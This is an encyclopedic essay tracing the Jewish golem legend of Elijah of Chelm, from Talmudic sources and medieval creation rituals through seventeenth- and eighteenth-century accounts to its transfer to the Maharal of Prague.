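# The golem of Chelm: the legend of a clay servant that would not stop growing

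## What is a golem, and who was Rabbi Elijah of Chelm?

In Jewish legend, a golem is a human figure made of earth and brought to life with holy names or letters. The golem of Chelm was the servant of Elijah Ba'al Shem, a sixteenth-century rabbi of the Jewish community in Chelm, in eastern Poland. In the best-known versions, the servant grows until Elijah fears what it might do, so he removes the name of God that keeps it alive, and it turns back into earth. In some versions the golem scars Elijah's face, and in others the falling clay crushes him to death.

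The tale combines a Jewish tradition of thought about using letters to make a man and a real rabbi about whom few records survive. The tradition is more than a thousand years older than the rabbi.

### The word, and Rava's silent man

The Hebrew word *golem* occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139:16, where the psalmist tells God "Your eyes saw my unformed limbs". The rabbis of the Talmud, a compilation of Jewish law and legend, used it for anything unformed or imperfect, and philosophers later used it for matter without form. Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, traced this development in an encyclopaedia article, available online as Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*.

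One of the primary texts in Sefaria's *The Golem* is a Talmudic passage that divides the day of Adam's creation into hours. In the first hour God gathers the dust, in the second he shapes it into a golem, in the third he extends the limbs, and in the fourth he puts in a soul. Adam is therefore briefly a golem, a body without a soul. A midrash (a rabbinic commentary on scripture) adds that this first golem lay from one end of the world to the other. The word was thus associated with enormous size long before anyone told of a servant that kept growing, though the midrash does not present the size as a danger.

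The later golem legends descend from a Talmudic story that does not use the word "golem." In tractate Sanhedrin (65b), Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian sage, says that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and cites a verse of Isaiah to show that sin prevents them. In the story that follows, Rava creates a man and sends it to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to it and gets no answer. Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025) translates Zeira's response as "You were created by one of our colleagues. Return to your dust!" Scholem translated the first half as a question about whether the visitor was one of the companions. In both translations, the man's silence reveals that it was artificially made. The man does not resist, and the passage does not explain how or why Rava made it.

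Immediately afterwards, the Talmud tells of two other sages, Hanina and Oshaya, who studied *Sefer Yetzirah*, the "Book of Creation", every Sabbath eve. Each time, a calf came into being for them, and they ate it. *Sefer Yetzirah* is a short, cryptic Hebrew work in which God makes the world by engraving, weighing and combining the twenty-two letters of the alphabet. Moshe Idel points out in *Golems and God* that scholars disagree sharply about when and where it originated. They also disagree about whether the surviving book is the one mentioned in the Talmud. The Talmud connects the book only with the calf, but medieval readers also connected it with making men.

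### The medieval ritual

The Hasidei Ashkenaz, a movement of Jewish pietists in Germany in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, did more with the book than any other readers. They fixed the meaning of the word golem as an artificial man and wrote down instructions for making one. The instructions by Eleazar of Worms, who died around 1230, appear in English in Sefaria's *Middle Age Golem*.

Eleazar requires the participants to purify themselves, put on white clothes and work in groups of two or three. They take soil from a place in the mountains where no one has ploughed, knead it with "living" water (water from a running source) and shape it into a body. *Sefer Yetzirah* assigns a letter to each part of the body, and the participants then go through the figure limb by limb, reciting combinations of each limb's letter with the other letters through what Eleazar calls the gates of the alphabet.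 Afterwards they repeat the combinations with each of five vowels, each time adding a letter from the four-letter name of God.

The gates are pairs of letters. Twenty-two letters form 22 × 21 ÷ 2 = 231 different pairs. *Sefer Gematriot*, a collection of traditions from the same pietist circles, has this number, while Eleazar's text, in the usual translation, has 221. Either way, the recitation runs to thousands of syllables.

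In other instructions, which Scholem summarised, the participants walk round the figure "as in a dance" while they combine the letters, and the golem rises and lives. To undo the work, they walk in the opposite direction and recite the same combinations in reverse order, and the golem sinks back lifeless. So from early on the procedure included a way to unmake the golem. It also carried a danger, which came from errors in the recitation rather than from the golem itself. Abraham Abulafia, a thirteenth-century Spanish kabbalist (a Jewish mystic), warned that if anyone mispronounced the letter governing a limb, the same limb of his own body would be displaced and injured.

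No early source mentions any practical benefit from making a golem. The art historian Emily Bilski (2016), in *Jewish Mysticism*, writes that the mystics cared about the act of creation and returned the golem to lifeless matter as soon as it had come alive. Scholem went further and took the rite as an ecstatic experience with a purely symbolic meaning. David Shyovitz, a historian of the pietists whose work Sefaria excerpts, disagrees. He argues that for Eleazar, the world, the year and man are all bodies built from the same letters, so a person who shapes a golem really is making a body, a world in miniature, and not merely inducing a state of mind. The texts may not settle which reading is right, but neither gives the golem a practical use.

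### Truth and death

In many legends, a simpler way to destroy a golem is for its maker to erase one letter from its forehead. The forehead bears the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", spelled aleph, mem, tav. Without the aleph it becomes *met*, "dead". The word is *emet* because the Talmud calls truth the seal of God.

The motif appears in a tale about the prophet Jeremiah and Ben Sira, who is Jeremiah's son in medieval legend. Idel dates the earliest version to between the eighth and eleventh centuries and considers it the first medieval legend about the creation of an artificial man. Ben Sira wants to study *Sefer Yetzirah* alone, but a heavenly voice tells him that two are better than one. He goes to Jeremiah, they study for three years, and a man comes into being with the words "The Lord God is truth" on its forehead and a knife in its hand. It begins to scrape away the aleph with the knife.

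Jeremiah asks why, and the golem answers with a parable. People admired a certain builder so much that they made him their king, but when others learned his craft, the people deserted him for the newcomers. The golem explains that people will desert God in the same way once human beings can do what he did. When the two scholars ask what they should do, the golem tells them to reverse the letters. They do, and it turns to dust and ashes. In *Sefer Gematriot* it also asks them never to make a man again, so that people will not go astray as they did in the generation of Enosh, which rabbinic tradition blames for the beginning of idolatry.

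Unlike Rava's golem, the one made by Jeremiah and Ben Sira can speak and reason. It also knows how to unmake a man, while its makers have only learned how to produce one. The golem does not threaten them. It wants to be unmade, and it fears how the public will react to its existence.

Scholem read the altered inscription as "God is dead". Idel objects that the first builder in the parable does not die but is only neglected, and that "dead" must refer to the creature. He also doubts that the warning was originally part of the story, since the heavenly voice permits the study that the golem then forbids. A similar warning occurs in *Nabatean Agriculture*, an Arabic book of the tenth century or earlier, in which a king stops a sorcerer from making another man for fear of corrupting the faith of the masses. Idel suggests that the Jewish tale either borrowed from it or shared a source with it.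 In a thirteenth-century kabbalistic retelling, Jeremiah reconciles the permission with the warning by concluding that one should study these matters to know the creator's power, but not put them into practice.

### From rite to household servant

In popular legend, the golem became a servant. Scholem's article in the Jewish Virtual Library places the first stories of golems that served their makers among German Jews in the fifteenth century, whereas Idel finds no emphasis on practical uses before the legends of the seventeenth. The two dates are compatible if people told such stories for generations before writing many of them down. In 1625 Joseph Solomon Delmedigo, a physician and scholar from Crete, wrote that many such tales went round by word of mouth, especially in Ashkenaz, the Jewish communities of Germany and its neighbours. He also reported that the eleventh-century poet Solomon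 ibn Gabirol had made a woman to wait on him. When someone denounced ibn Gabirol to the authorities, he showed them that she was not a complete being and took her apart into the pieces of wood and hinges from which he had built her.

Scholem identified several strands in the later legend. One came from Italian tales, current since the tenth century, in which a parchment bearing the name of God revives a corpse, and removing the parchment lets the corpse die again. Another was related to non-Jewish ideas about the homunculus, the little man that the physician Paracelsus proposed to make by alchemy. A third, absent from the older Jewish texts described above, was a servant that grows every day and that its maker must return to dust before it overpowers the household. According to Scholem, legends of this last kind first appeared in connection with Elijah of Chelm.

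### The rabbi of Chelm

The historian Shnayer Leiman writes in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?* that "we know precious little" about Elijah. Elijah, the son of Aaron Judah, was rabbi of Chelm, a town that is also the home of the fools of Jewish humour, who appear in separate tales. In 1564 he and other rabbis, including Solomon Luria, one of the leading Polish authorities on Jewish law, allowed an *agunah* (a woman still legally bound to an absent husband) to remarry. He was buried in Chelm, and pilgrims visited his grave until the Second World War. His title, *ba'al shem* ("master of the Name"), belonged to men who people believed could work wonders with the names of God.

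Reference works conventionally put his death in 1583, but his birth is much less certain. Some give 1550, which is hard to believe because he would have been only fourteen when he signed a ruling with Luria in 1564. Others give about 1520, which fits the ruling better, but the same biographical sketches date his studies at Luria's academy to around 1565, a year after the ruling. Only the date of the ruling looks firm, and the others look like later guesses.

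Leiman distinguishes between the sources from Elijah's own time, which prove that he existed, and the sources for the story that he made a golem, which date from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

Two of the later witnesses were Elijah's descendants, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi (1656–1718) and Ashkenazi's son Jacob Emden (1697–1776), both prominent authorities on Jewish law. Many books call Elijah the grandfather of Tzvi Ashkenazi, because Ashkenazi calls him *zekeni*, which can mean either "my grandfather" or "my ancestor" in Hebrew. *Golems, forgeries and images of disrobed women in rabbinic literature* (2010), a post on the blog On the Main Line, shows that only "my ancestor" fits the dates. Ashkenazi was born seventy-three years after Elijah's death. If Ashkenazi's father had been Elijah's son, he would have been in his seventies when Ashkenazi was born, and at least thirty-three years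 older than his father-in-law, Ephraim ha-Kohen, who was born in 1616.

Emden's memoir, *Megillat Sefer*, gives the real connection. Ephraim, Tzvi Ashkenazi's maternal grandfather, had married the daughter of one of Elijah's grandsons. Taken literally, this puts Elijah five generations above Ashkenazi, so any story passed down in the family had gone through several people who never knew Elijah. It also favours the earlier birth date, because if Elijah was born in 1550, he and his descendants would have had to have children young for his great-granddaughter to be old enough to marry Ephraim.

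Elijah of Chelm has also been confused with Elijah Loanz of Worms (1564–1636), a kabbalist and author known as Elijah Ba'al Shem. Loanz had studied under Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, the Maharal, who created the most famous golem, according to later legend. Leiman traces the error through a series of books, each based on an earlier one, from a 1997 essay to a 1905 commentary, an introduction printed in Warsaw in 1883, and finally *Seder ha-Dorot*, a chronicle by Yehiel Heilprin (died 1746). Heilprin places Elijah Ba'al Shem in both Chelm and Worms, credits him with a commentary on the Zohar, the central work of Kabbalah, and adds that he created a man using holy names.

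Elijah of Chelm was the son of Aaron Judah, and Loanz was the son of Moses. Each is buried in the city he served. Loanz was born in the year that Elijah of Chelm gave his ruling with Luria. Leiman notes that nobody ever suggested Loanz made a golem, and nothing indicates that Elijah of Chelm studied with the Maharal or even visited Prague. Once the books had merged the two men, however, there seemed to be a documented disciple of the Maharal who had made a golem, and some modern writers took him for the historical figure behind the Prague legend.

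## What do the earliest accounts say happened?

The story of a servant that outgrows its maker first appeared in print in 1674, ninety-one years after the usual date for Elijah's death. An older Hebrew text describes a golem that works hard, causes no trouble and turns to dust when its maker decides to stop. Later writers disagreed about where the Name was, how the rabbi removed it and whether he survived.

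### The Polish manuscript

An anonymous Polish kabbalist, writing between about 1630 and 1650, had heard the story "from several respectable persons". They told him that Rabbi Eliyahu, a master of the Name who had lived "close to our time", made a creature that did hard work for him over a long period. The word *emet* hung at its neck. Eventually the rabbi removed the word, "for a certain reason", and the creature turned to dust.

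A date of 1630–1650 fits this text better than the 1730–1750 that some reference pages now give, since a writer of the 1730s would hardly have placed Elijah, who died in 1583, close to his own time. If the earlier date is right, the text was written 47 to 67 years after Elijah's death. Several people already knew the story by then, so it had probably begun to circulate within a generation or two of his death.

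The kabbalist uses the word *golem* in the philosophers' sense, for the raw material and not the finished servant. He writes that Elijah made the creature out of *golem* and *tzurah*, matter and form. The passage does not mention Chelm, and the identification of this Elijah as the one from Chelm rests on the name, the title and the date.

This manuscript does not mention the golem growing, and Elijah removes the whole word *emet* from its neck rather than erasing the aleph. Popular accounts often attribute both the growth and the erased letter to it. Readers who know the later versions can easily assume the golem grew, because the manuscript explains Elijah's action only with the phrase "for a certain reason." That reason may have been growth, but the golem's work may also have been finished, or someone may have complained to the authorities, as happened to Solomon ibn Gabirol in the tale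 about his wooden maid.

### Arnold's letter and the boots

The story of the growing golem comes from a Christian book, *Joh. Christophori Wagenseilii Sota*, which the Hebraist Johann Christoph Wagenseil published in 1674. The book contains the tractate of the Mishnah (the oldest code of rabbinic law) that deals with wives suspected of adultery. It also includes a letter in which the German poet Christoph Arnold described how Polish Jews made servants out of clay.

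Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem* quotes the letter at length. Arnold begins with what he presents as a general custom. Polish Jews say certain prayers, keep certain fasts, shape a man from clay and speak the *shem hamephorash*, the explicit name of God, over it. The figure comes to life. It cannot speak, but it understands orders and does all kinds of housework, and its owners do not allow it out of the house. They write *emet* on its forehead. It is very small at first and grows every day until it is larger than anyone else in the household. Its strength would then threaten them all, so they quickly erase the aleph, and the golem collapses into clay. (The English version on Culture.pl has "feast days" where a later German retelling has fast days. Fasting makes more sense as preparation for a ritual that Eleazar of Worms began with purification.)

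In Arnold's account, every golem grows, so the people who make golems destroy them in time. Rabbi Elias, a *ba'al shem* in Poland, waited too long. His golem became so tall that he could no longer reach its forehead, so he ordered it to take off his boots, planning to wipe away the letter when it bent down. He erased the letter, but he was sitting on a bench in front of the golem, and when it turned back into mud, its weight crushed him.

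Arnold does not explain why Elias waited so long. In his account, the golem never rebels. It obeys its last order, and Elias's plan to reach the letter depends on that obedience. The plan works, but Elias does not foresee where the mud will fall, and it kills him.

Arnold does not name Chelm. Cathy Gelbin of the University of Manchester notes in *The Golem: From Enlightenment Monster to Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that modern readers assume his Elias was Elijah of Chelm. This seems a safe assumption, because the name, title and country all match, and Elijah's descendants had a similar story. In her summary of the letter, Gelbin puts the word *emet* on an amulet, but the passages Culture.pl quotes put it on the golem's forehead.

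### Can a golem make up a minyan?

The first surviving statement about the golem by a member of Elijah's family appeared in 1712, in the collected responsa (written answers to questions of Jewish law) of Tzvi Ashkenazi. In responsum 93, he asks whether a man made using *Sefer Yetzirah* could count towards a minyan, the ten people required for prayers such as Kaddish. He cites the man Rava made in the Talmud and the one people said his ancestor Elijah, head of the rabbinical court of Chelm, had made, but gives no further details about Elijah's golem.

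The rest of Ashkenazi's discussion is legal argument. He cites Leviticus 22:32 against counting the golem, because it says God is to be sanctified "within the children of Israel", and a man of clay does not obviously belong to that group. He cites a Talmudic discussion of King Saul's daughter Michal in favor of counting it. The second book of Samuel refers to Michal's five children, although her sister Merav bore them. The Talmud explains that Michal raised them, and infers that anyone who brings up an orphan at home counts as the child's parent. If raising a child is enough to be its parent, perhaps creating one is too. The handiwork of the righteous is their offspring, so a righteous man's golem might belong to the children of Israel.

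Ashkenazi concludes that such a creature cannot count as one of the ten needed for communal prayer. He reasons from the story of Rabbi Zeira, who told the man Rava had made to return to its dust. If the creature could have counted, it would have had a use, and Zeira would not have destroyed it.

Ashkenazi argues from Genesis 9:6 that Zeira was not guilty of bloodshed when he destroyed the man Rava had made. The verse requires the death of anyone who sheds human blood. Translators usually render its Hebrew phrase *ba-adam* as "by man", but it can also mean "in man". Ashkenazi takes the phrase to describe the victim, so that the verse protects only a human being formed inside another, in a mother's womb. Rava's man had no mother, so the verse did not protect it. Ashkenazi concedes that the verse has other interpretations.

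Ashkenazi's ruling depends on whether the golem was useful. He mentions murder in the responsum only to clear away an objection. Even though destroying the golem was not murder, he writes, Zeira should have kept it if it had any benefit. Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025), which draws on Yosie Levine's biography of Ashkenazi, instead has him conclude that the creature had never been fully human because Zeira was not considered a murderer. The argument from usefulness is rather weak, because it assumes that one more man for prayers would have been reason enough to keep a golem and that Zeira had thought of this. It also leaves open what kind of being Ashkenazi thought a golem was. Levine's description of it as "little more than a soulless brute" goes beyond the responsum, which does not discuss souls.

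According to Jewish Journal, later rabbis also asked whether a golem could perform ritual slaughter, whether its corpse would cause ritual impurity, and whether a lost object it found would belong to the golem or to its maker.

Many readers also mistakenly believe that responsum 93 tells the story of the growing golem. Jeremy Dauber's *Three Golems I Have Known* (2023) quotes it that way. The quotation opens with Ashkenazi's reference to his ancestor and then, after an ellipsis, describes a creature that grew larger and stronger until the frightened rabbi tore the Name from its forehead, and it fell and scratched his face. The text after the ellipsis is not in the responsum. It closely resembles what Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, wrote, and at some point somebody seems to have joined the father's sentence to the son's story. Dauber also calls the result a seventeenth-century account. The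 error makes the family's written version of the growth story look decades older than it is, and almost as old as Arnold's.

Ashkenazi may well have known about the golem's growth anyway, but it would not have helped his argument. Zeira destroyed a harmless golem, which suggests that he saw no value in it. A rabbi's decision to destroy a dangerous golem would not show whether it could have joined a minyan.

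### What Emden heard from his father

In 1714, two years after the responsa, the Christian orientalist Johann Jakob Schudt retold the story of the Polish rabbi Elias in a large work on the curiosities of the Jews. Gelbin finds that Schudt traced the golem through earlier Christian writings and treated it as a sign of sorcery and of "Kabbalist lies". Because he depended on Arnold and Arnold's predecessors, his account cannot corroborate theirs. Schudt influenced the German Romantics, who took up the golem a century later.

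Emden had a different source. In *She'elat Ya'avetz*, his collection of responsa (II:82), he tells the story as an aside that he "heard from my father's holy mouth". In Leiman's translation of this account, Elijah saw the golem growing larger and larger and feared that it would destroy the universe. While he was removing the Holy Name embedded in its forehead, the golem injured him and left a scar on his face. Once the Name was out, the golem crumbled to dust.

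Culture.pl treats this as basically Arnold's story without the play on *emet* and with a milder ending, but there are other differences. There are no boots, and Elijah reaches the forehead easily, without a trick. He acts because he is afraid of what the golem will become, while Arnold's Elias acts after it has already grown out of reach. The feared damage also extends to the whole universe, rather than just the members of one household.

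Emden told the story more than once, and the dates have become confused. Leiman points to parallels in three other books: *Migdal Oz*, printed at Altona in 1748, *Mitpachat Sefarim*, printed there in 1768, and the autobiography *Megillat Sefer*, in an edition published in Warsaw in 1896. Popular accounts often quote the responsum but attribute it to the autobiography and date it to 1748, the year *Migdal Oz* was printed. Others date Emden's version to around 1700 or the early eighteenth century, which fits when he heard the story from his father better than when he wrote it down. Emden was about twenty when his father died, so he heard it as a child or a young man, and the earliest of the dated printings came out thirty years after that death.

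In the autobiography, too, the golem scratches its master's face. The passage that Dauber quotes, if it is indeed Emden's, shows how much the details could change between tellings. In this version the Name is written on parchment fastened to the golem's forehead, and the Name itself makes the golem larger and stronger. Elijah fears "havoc and destruction", which is vaguer than the end of the universe, and has to find the courage to tear the parchment away. The golem then drops like a clod of earth, scratching him as it falls.

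The two versions differ over how the rabbi got hurt. In *She'elat Ya'avetz*, he is injured while still extracting the Name, so the golem may be resisting. In the parchment version, the falling body injures him, as in Arnold's letter, but less severely. Modern summaries differ in the same way. In Gelbin's, the golem slaps its maker, while in Culture.pl's, the collapse leaves him cut and bruised. Emden's short account leaves unclear whether the golem meant to hurt anyone.

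### Grimm's retelling

In 1808 Jacob Grimm, later famous for the fairy tales, published a short notice about the golem in *Zeitung für Einsiedler* ("Journal for Hermits"), a periodical of the Heidelberg Romantics. The notice repeats Arnold's account with small changes. In it, Polish Jews pray, fast, make a man of clay or loam and speak the Name over it. They call it Golem and use it for housework, but never let it leave the house alone. It grows every day, and out of fear its owners rub out the first letter of the word on its forehead.

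Grimm then tells of one man who carelessly let his golem grow too tall, ordered it to pull off his boots, erased the letter and died under the clay. The carelessness is not in Arnold's letter. Grimm also replaces Rabbi Elias with an unnamed Jew, and a reader of Grimm alone would have no reason to connect the story with Chelm. His notice was influential, but it is not an independent source for the legend.

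| Source | Place of the Name | Growth | Method of deactivation | Harm to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish kabbalist, about 1630–1650 | *Emet* hangs at the neck | None | Takes the word from the neck | None |
| Arnold, 1674 | Spoken over the figure; *emet* on the forehead | Daily, until he cannot reach the forehead | Orders it to remove his boots and erases the aleph | Falling mud crushes him |
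| Ashkenazi, 1712 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned for Elijah's golem | Not mentioned |
| Emden, *She'elat Ya'avetz* II:82 | Embedded in the forehead | Larger and larger | Pulls out the Name | A scarred face |
| Parchment version quoted by Dauber, probably Emden's | On parchment fastened to the forehead | Larger and stronger, because of the Name | Tears off the parchment | A scratched face, from the fall |
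| Grimm, 1808 | Spoken over the figure; *emet* on the forehead | Daily, until he cannot reach the forehead | Orders it to remove his boots and erases the first letter | Falling clay crushes him |

### Did Arnold and Emden hear the same story?

Schudt and Grimm retold earlier accounts, so the evidence for an early tradition that the golem kept growing comes from Arnold and Emden. If Emden took the motif from print, the only independent source is Arnold, a Christian who reported what he understood Polish Jews to say.

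Emden could have read the story in print, since by 1748 Arnold's letter had been available for seventy-four years and Schudt's book for thirty-four. Gelbin doubts that modern golem stories came from an old Yiddish folk culture. She argues that they arose at least partly from accounts by Christian German authors, which Jewish writers then tried to reclaim. The surviving texts give her some support. The first to describe a growing golem is Christian, and neither the older Hebrew manuscript nor the brief notice of Elijah in Heilprin's chronicle mentions growth.

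But the details of Emden's account make borrowing from Arnold less likely. Someone who copied Arnold would have had to leave out the most memorable parts: the boots, the unreachable forehead, the erased letter and the death. Emden also agrees with the Polish kabbalist, not Arnold, on how the golem was deactivated. In both Hebrew accounts Elijah removes the whole inscription, and nobody turns "truth" into "dead". Emden names his father as his informant. His father was eighteen when Arnold's letter appeared, and by 1712 was citing reports about Elijah's golem that he connected with *Sefer Yetzirah*, a book that Arnold's description of the ritual does not mention.

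Arnold and Emden probably knew two versions of a story that Jews were already telling by 1674, so their accounts are separate evidence for the story but not for anything that happened in Chelm. Their agreement also doesn't show that the golem's growth was part of the legend in Elijah's lifetime. That detail may have been added after the Polish kabbalist wrote, or his informants may have known it but told him only the outline.

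The Christian setting could still have coloured Arnold's version. In 1614 Samuel Brenz, a convert from Judaism, had reportedly attributed the golem to Jewish sorcery, so German readers had encountered it as an accusation sixty years before Arnold's story. Arnold's most suspect claim is that making golems was an ordinary domestic custom. In the Talmud only the righteous can create, and the Polish kabbalist treats Elijah's servant as one man's remarkable feat. Arnold instead describes a household practice with its own routine for disposal, which makes a whole community look like magicians.

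It is harder to judge whether the golem crushed Elijah to death. A sorcerer killed by his own creation would have pleased a Christian audience, and no Hebrew source of the period has Elijah die that way. But Emden and his father, who also told the story, were describing a revered ancestor, so both had good reason to prefer a version in which he survived with a scar.

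## How did the story pass to Prague, and what stayed in Chelm?

Stories about Elijah's golem probably began within a generation or two of his death. The more famous Maharal of Prague died in 1609, but the earliest known text that credits him with a golem dates from 1834. This 225-year gap is the main reason to think the Prague legend is younger.

### Two centuries without a golem in Prague

The Maharal wrote at length but never mentioned making a golem. Leiman, in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, finds no mention of one in the chronicle of the Maharal's pupil David Gans, on the Maharal's tombstone, or in the first full biography, which appeared in 1745. One line on the tombstone means only that nobody could relate all his good deeds, but believers in the legend quote part of it, "it is not possible to relate", as a hint at the golem.

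A writer's silence about the Maharal's golem proves little unless he had occasion to mention it, as two authors did. In 1615 Zalman Zvi Aufhausen, a Jew in Germany, answered Samuel Brenz's accusation that Jews made golems by sorcery. Aufhausen replied that Jews had lost the ability after Talmudic times, and that the golems of the German lands were born from their mothers' bodies. He was defending his community and had good reason to deny the charge, but Leiman argues that he could hardly have written this if the Maharal's golem had been walking about Prague ten or twenty years earlier.

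The other author is Yedidiah Tiah Weil, a Talmudist who was born in Prague and lived there for many years. In a 1780 sermon, he tried to prove that golems had existed close to his own time. He named Elijah of Chelm and Avigdor Kara, a Prague rabbi who died in 1439, among their makers. He left out the Maharal, even though he wanted famous examples and knew Prague.

A satire by Rabbi Saul Berlin, written in 1784, comes closer to linking the Maharal with a golem. Berlin lists miracles that every Jew supposedly knew about. In one, the Maharal brings the Prague Castle down from heaven when he entertains the emperor Rudolf II. The next miracle is a golem whose dust "still remains stored away", but Berlin credits it to a Rabbi Naftali, almost certainly Naftali Katz, once chief rabbi of Posen (now Poznań). On the Main Line points out that Berlin was a great-grandson of Tzvi Ashkenazi, and guesses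 that he did not want to mock his ancestor Elijah. That might explain why Berlin did not credit the golem to Elijah, but not why he chose Naftali over the Maharal, whom he had just mentioned.

The castle story also shows that legends about other men could come to be told about the Maharal. It was first printed in seventeenth-century Prague, with Rabbi Adam Ba'al Shem as its hero. In 1831–32 the historian Julius Max Schottky recorded that Prague's Jews still told it about the Maharal. He suggested that the Maharal had really used a camera obscura to show the emperor an image of the castle.

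### The first printed versions

Scholars have repeatedly moved back the date of the first known printed link between the Maharal and a golem. The historian Hillel Kieval put it in 1841. Leiman moved it to 1837, the year of Berthold Auerbach's novel *Spinoza*. Then On the Main Line's *An earlier written source for the Golem of the Maharal from 1836* (2009) reproduced a notice by the poet Ludwig August Frankl from a Viennese periodical of 16 November 1836.

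*The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (On the Main Line, 2011) identifies a source even earlier than Frankl, a footnote in *Der jüdische Gil Blas* ("The Jewish Gil Blas"), a comic novel that Joseph Seligmann Kohn published anonymously in Leipzig in 1834. The literary scholars Edan Dekel and Gantt Gurley also trace the golem tale to this novel, along with two other well-known legends about the Maharal, in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (2025).

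One reader of the blog suspected that Kohn added the footnote in a later edition, because a September 1834 review mentions the Maharal but not the golem. But the reviewer could easily have skipped a footnote, and a bookseller's description of a copy dated 1834 places the golem in a long note beginning on page 19.

The note explains a custom of the Altneuschul, Prague's Old-New Synagogue. The Maharal has made an "automaton of clay" and each evening slips a different talisman bearing the Name into its mouth. One Friday he goes to prayers without changing the talisman. The golem takes his forgetfulness as a release from service and rages until the building shakes. The congregation has started the psalm that brings in the Sabbath, but the Sabbath does not begin until they finish it, so the rabbi orders them to stop. He hurries home and puts in the Sabbath talisman, and the golem calms down. In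 memory of this, Kohn writes, the congregation still recites the psalm twice, a quarter of an hour apart.

Kohn's golem does not grow or defend anyone, and nobody destroys it. In the bookseller's summary of the legend, however, the Maharal makes the golem to protect the Jews from persecution and later returns it to lifeless clay. Modern readers evidently have trouble distinguishing the versions.

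Other writers soon enlarged the tale. Kohn also tells how the Maharal tricked a child's ghost into revealing the cause of a plague, but the golem has no part in that story. In Gustav Philippson's ballad of 1841, the Maharal makes the golem to find the cause of the plague. Leopold Weisel's version appeared in 1847 in *Sippurim*, Wolf Pascheles's anthology of Prague Jewish tales, and became the standard one for about sixty years. Weisel calls the rabbi "a skilled mechanic" who had built himself an automaton, and, as Gelbin notes, the rabbi comes to no harm.

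These early versions are in German, and On the Main Line attributes this to the Romantic fashion for collecting folklore. Some of the writers said or implied that they had heard the story rather than read it. Auerbach has an old maidservant tell it, and Abraham Tendlau, who printed a version in 1842, wrote that he knew it only from oral tradition. The legend is therefore probably older than Kohn's footnote. Leiman places its origin between 1780 and 1835, almost certainly in Prague but perhaps in Posen.

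### Transfer, invention or literature?

Gershom Scholem thought that storytellers had transferred the legend from Elijah to the Maharal. In his Jewish Virtual Library article, he wrote that this apparently happened in the second half of the eighteenth century. According to Culture.pl, he considered it very unlikely that the Prague legend had arisen independently, and some scholars think that Hasidim, members of the Jewish revivalist movement then spreading through Poland, brought the tale to Prague.

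Weil's sermon gives this theory some support by showing that a rabbi from Prague knew of Elijah's golem by 1780. But it also suggests that the transfer had not yet happened, or at least that Weil had not heard of it. A pupil does not seem to have carried the story from one rabbi to the other, because Elijah was not the Maharal's disciple, and Leiman finds no source before the twentieth century in which any of the Maharal's disciples makes a golem.

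*Pursuing the Golem of Prague* (Kieval, 1997) treats the legend as "the invention of a tradition", historians' term for recent customs and beliefs that people take to be ancient. According to Culture.pl, Kieval observed that the Maharal was interested in mystical speculation but had no reputation for practical Kabbalah, the use of holy names to work wonders. Gelbin describes the Prague authors as young Jewish reformers and intellectuals. They linked the golem with the German-speaking Enlightenment by choosing a learned rabbi from an imperial capital.

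Dekel and Gurley (2013), in *How the Golem Came to Prague*, propose that the story reached Prague through literary retellings. Golem tales had been told about various rabbis in various places. Non-Jewish writers, beginning with Grimm in 1808, retold the story with few names or places, and Jewish writers then centered it on Prague and its best-known rabbi. Besides Frankl, they discuss the Danish Jewish novelist Meïr Goldschmidt, whose 1845 version earlier golem scholars had overlooked. In the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*, Gurley calls this kind of change "ecotypification", in which a story takes on the details of each new place but keeps its basic structure.

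The literary route explains the spread of the Prague legend better than its origin. Grimm had dropped Elijah's name, but Kohn's tale shares almost nothing with Grimm's except a clay servant that its maker loses control of. To adapt Grimm's version, Kohn would have had to discard the growth, the word on the forehead and the boots, and then invent an explanation for a synagogue custom. It seems more likely that he was repeating a story people told in Prague.

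Leiman suggests two ways the story could have arisen in Prague instead of coming from Chelm. In one, it was first told about Kara, a Prague rabbi. Many people in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries believed he had written a kabbalistic book that describes how to make a golem, which may be why he was credited with making one. By the end of the eighteenth century few remembered him, while printers were reissuing the works of the Maharal, also a Prague rabbi, so the story may have shifted from Kara to the Maharal.

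The second alternative is Posen, where the Maharal had also been a rabbi. According to an oral tradition from 1835, he made the golem there, and its remains lay under the eaves of the old synagogue. The tradition was not printed until 1930, but if the 1835 date is right, a footnote in a Leipzig novel is unlikely to have produced a rival legend in another city within a year. Naftali Katz had also been rabbi of Posen, and Leiman suggests that Berlin may have heard of the Posen golem and credited it to the wrong man. If so, some people already associated the Maharal with a golem in 1784, and Berlin's satire is not evidence that they didn't.

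Elijah's golem may still have been the model, since Weil could name it and it was the most recent famous example. But nothing in Kohn's text points specifically to Chelm, and Scholem was more confident of a direct transfer than the surviving texts justify.

### From a forgotten Sabbath to a defender

In the stories about Elijah, the golem becomes dangerous because it grows. The Prague golem is strong enough from the start, and it gets out of control when the rabbi, who must change its talisman regularly, forgets to do so. Later versions add an ending closer to Elijah's. In the one retold by the Jewish Museum Berlin, the Maharal pulls the Name from the golem's mouth, the golem falls to dust, and he resolves never to make another.

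A Polish-Jewish tale set in 1800 also involves a Sabbath mistake. In Culture.pl's version, Rabbi Dovid Yaffe of Drahichyn, now in Belarus, had a golem that lit the stoves on the Sabbath, when Jewish law forbids Jews to kindle fire. Yaffe gave the golem its orders a day ahead. He once got an order wrong, and the golem burned down the town.

Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, changed the golem's purpose. Leviant (2008) writes in *Golem Revival* that the Maharal's golem did only domestic work in all earlier tales. In Rosenberg's 1909 book, *Nifla'ot Maharal* ("The Wondrous Deeds of the Maharal"), the golem protects the Jews of Prague from the blood libel, the false accusation that Jews murdered Christians to use their blood in rituals. The Maharal makes the golem in 1580 and destroys it in 1590, and in between it helps him expose the people who plant evidence against Jews. The National Library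 of Israel describes the book as detective fiction with the golem as the "loyal sidekick".

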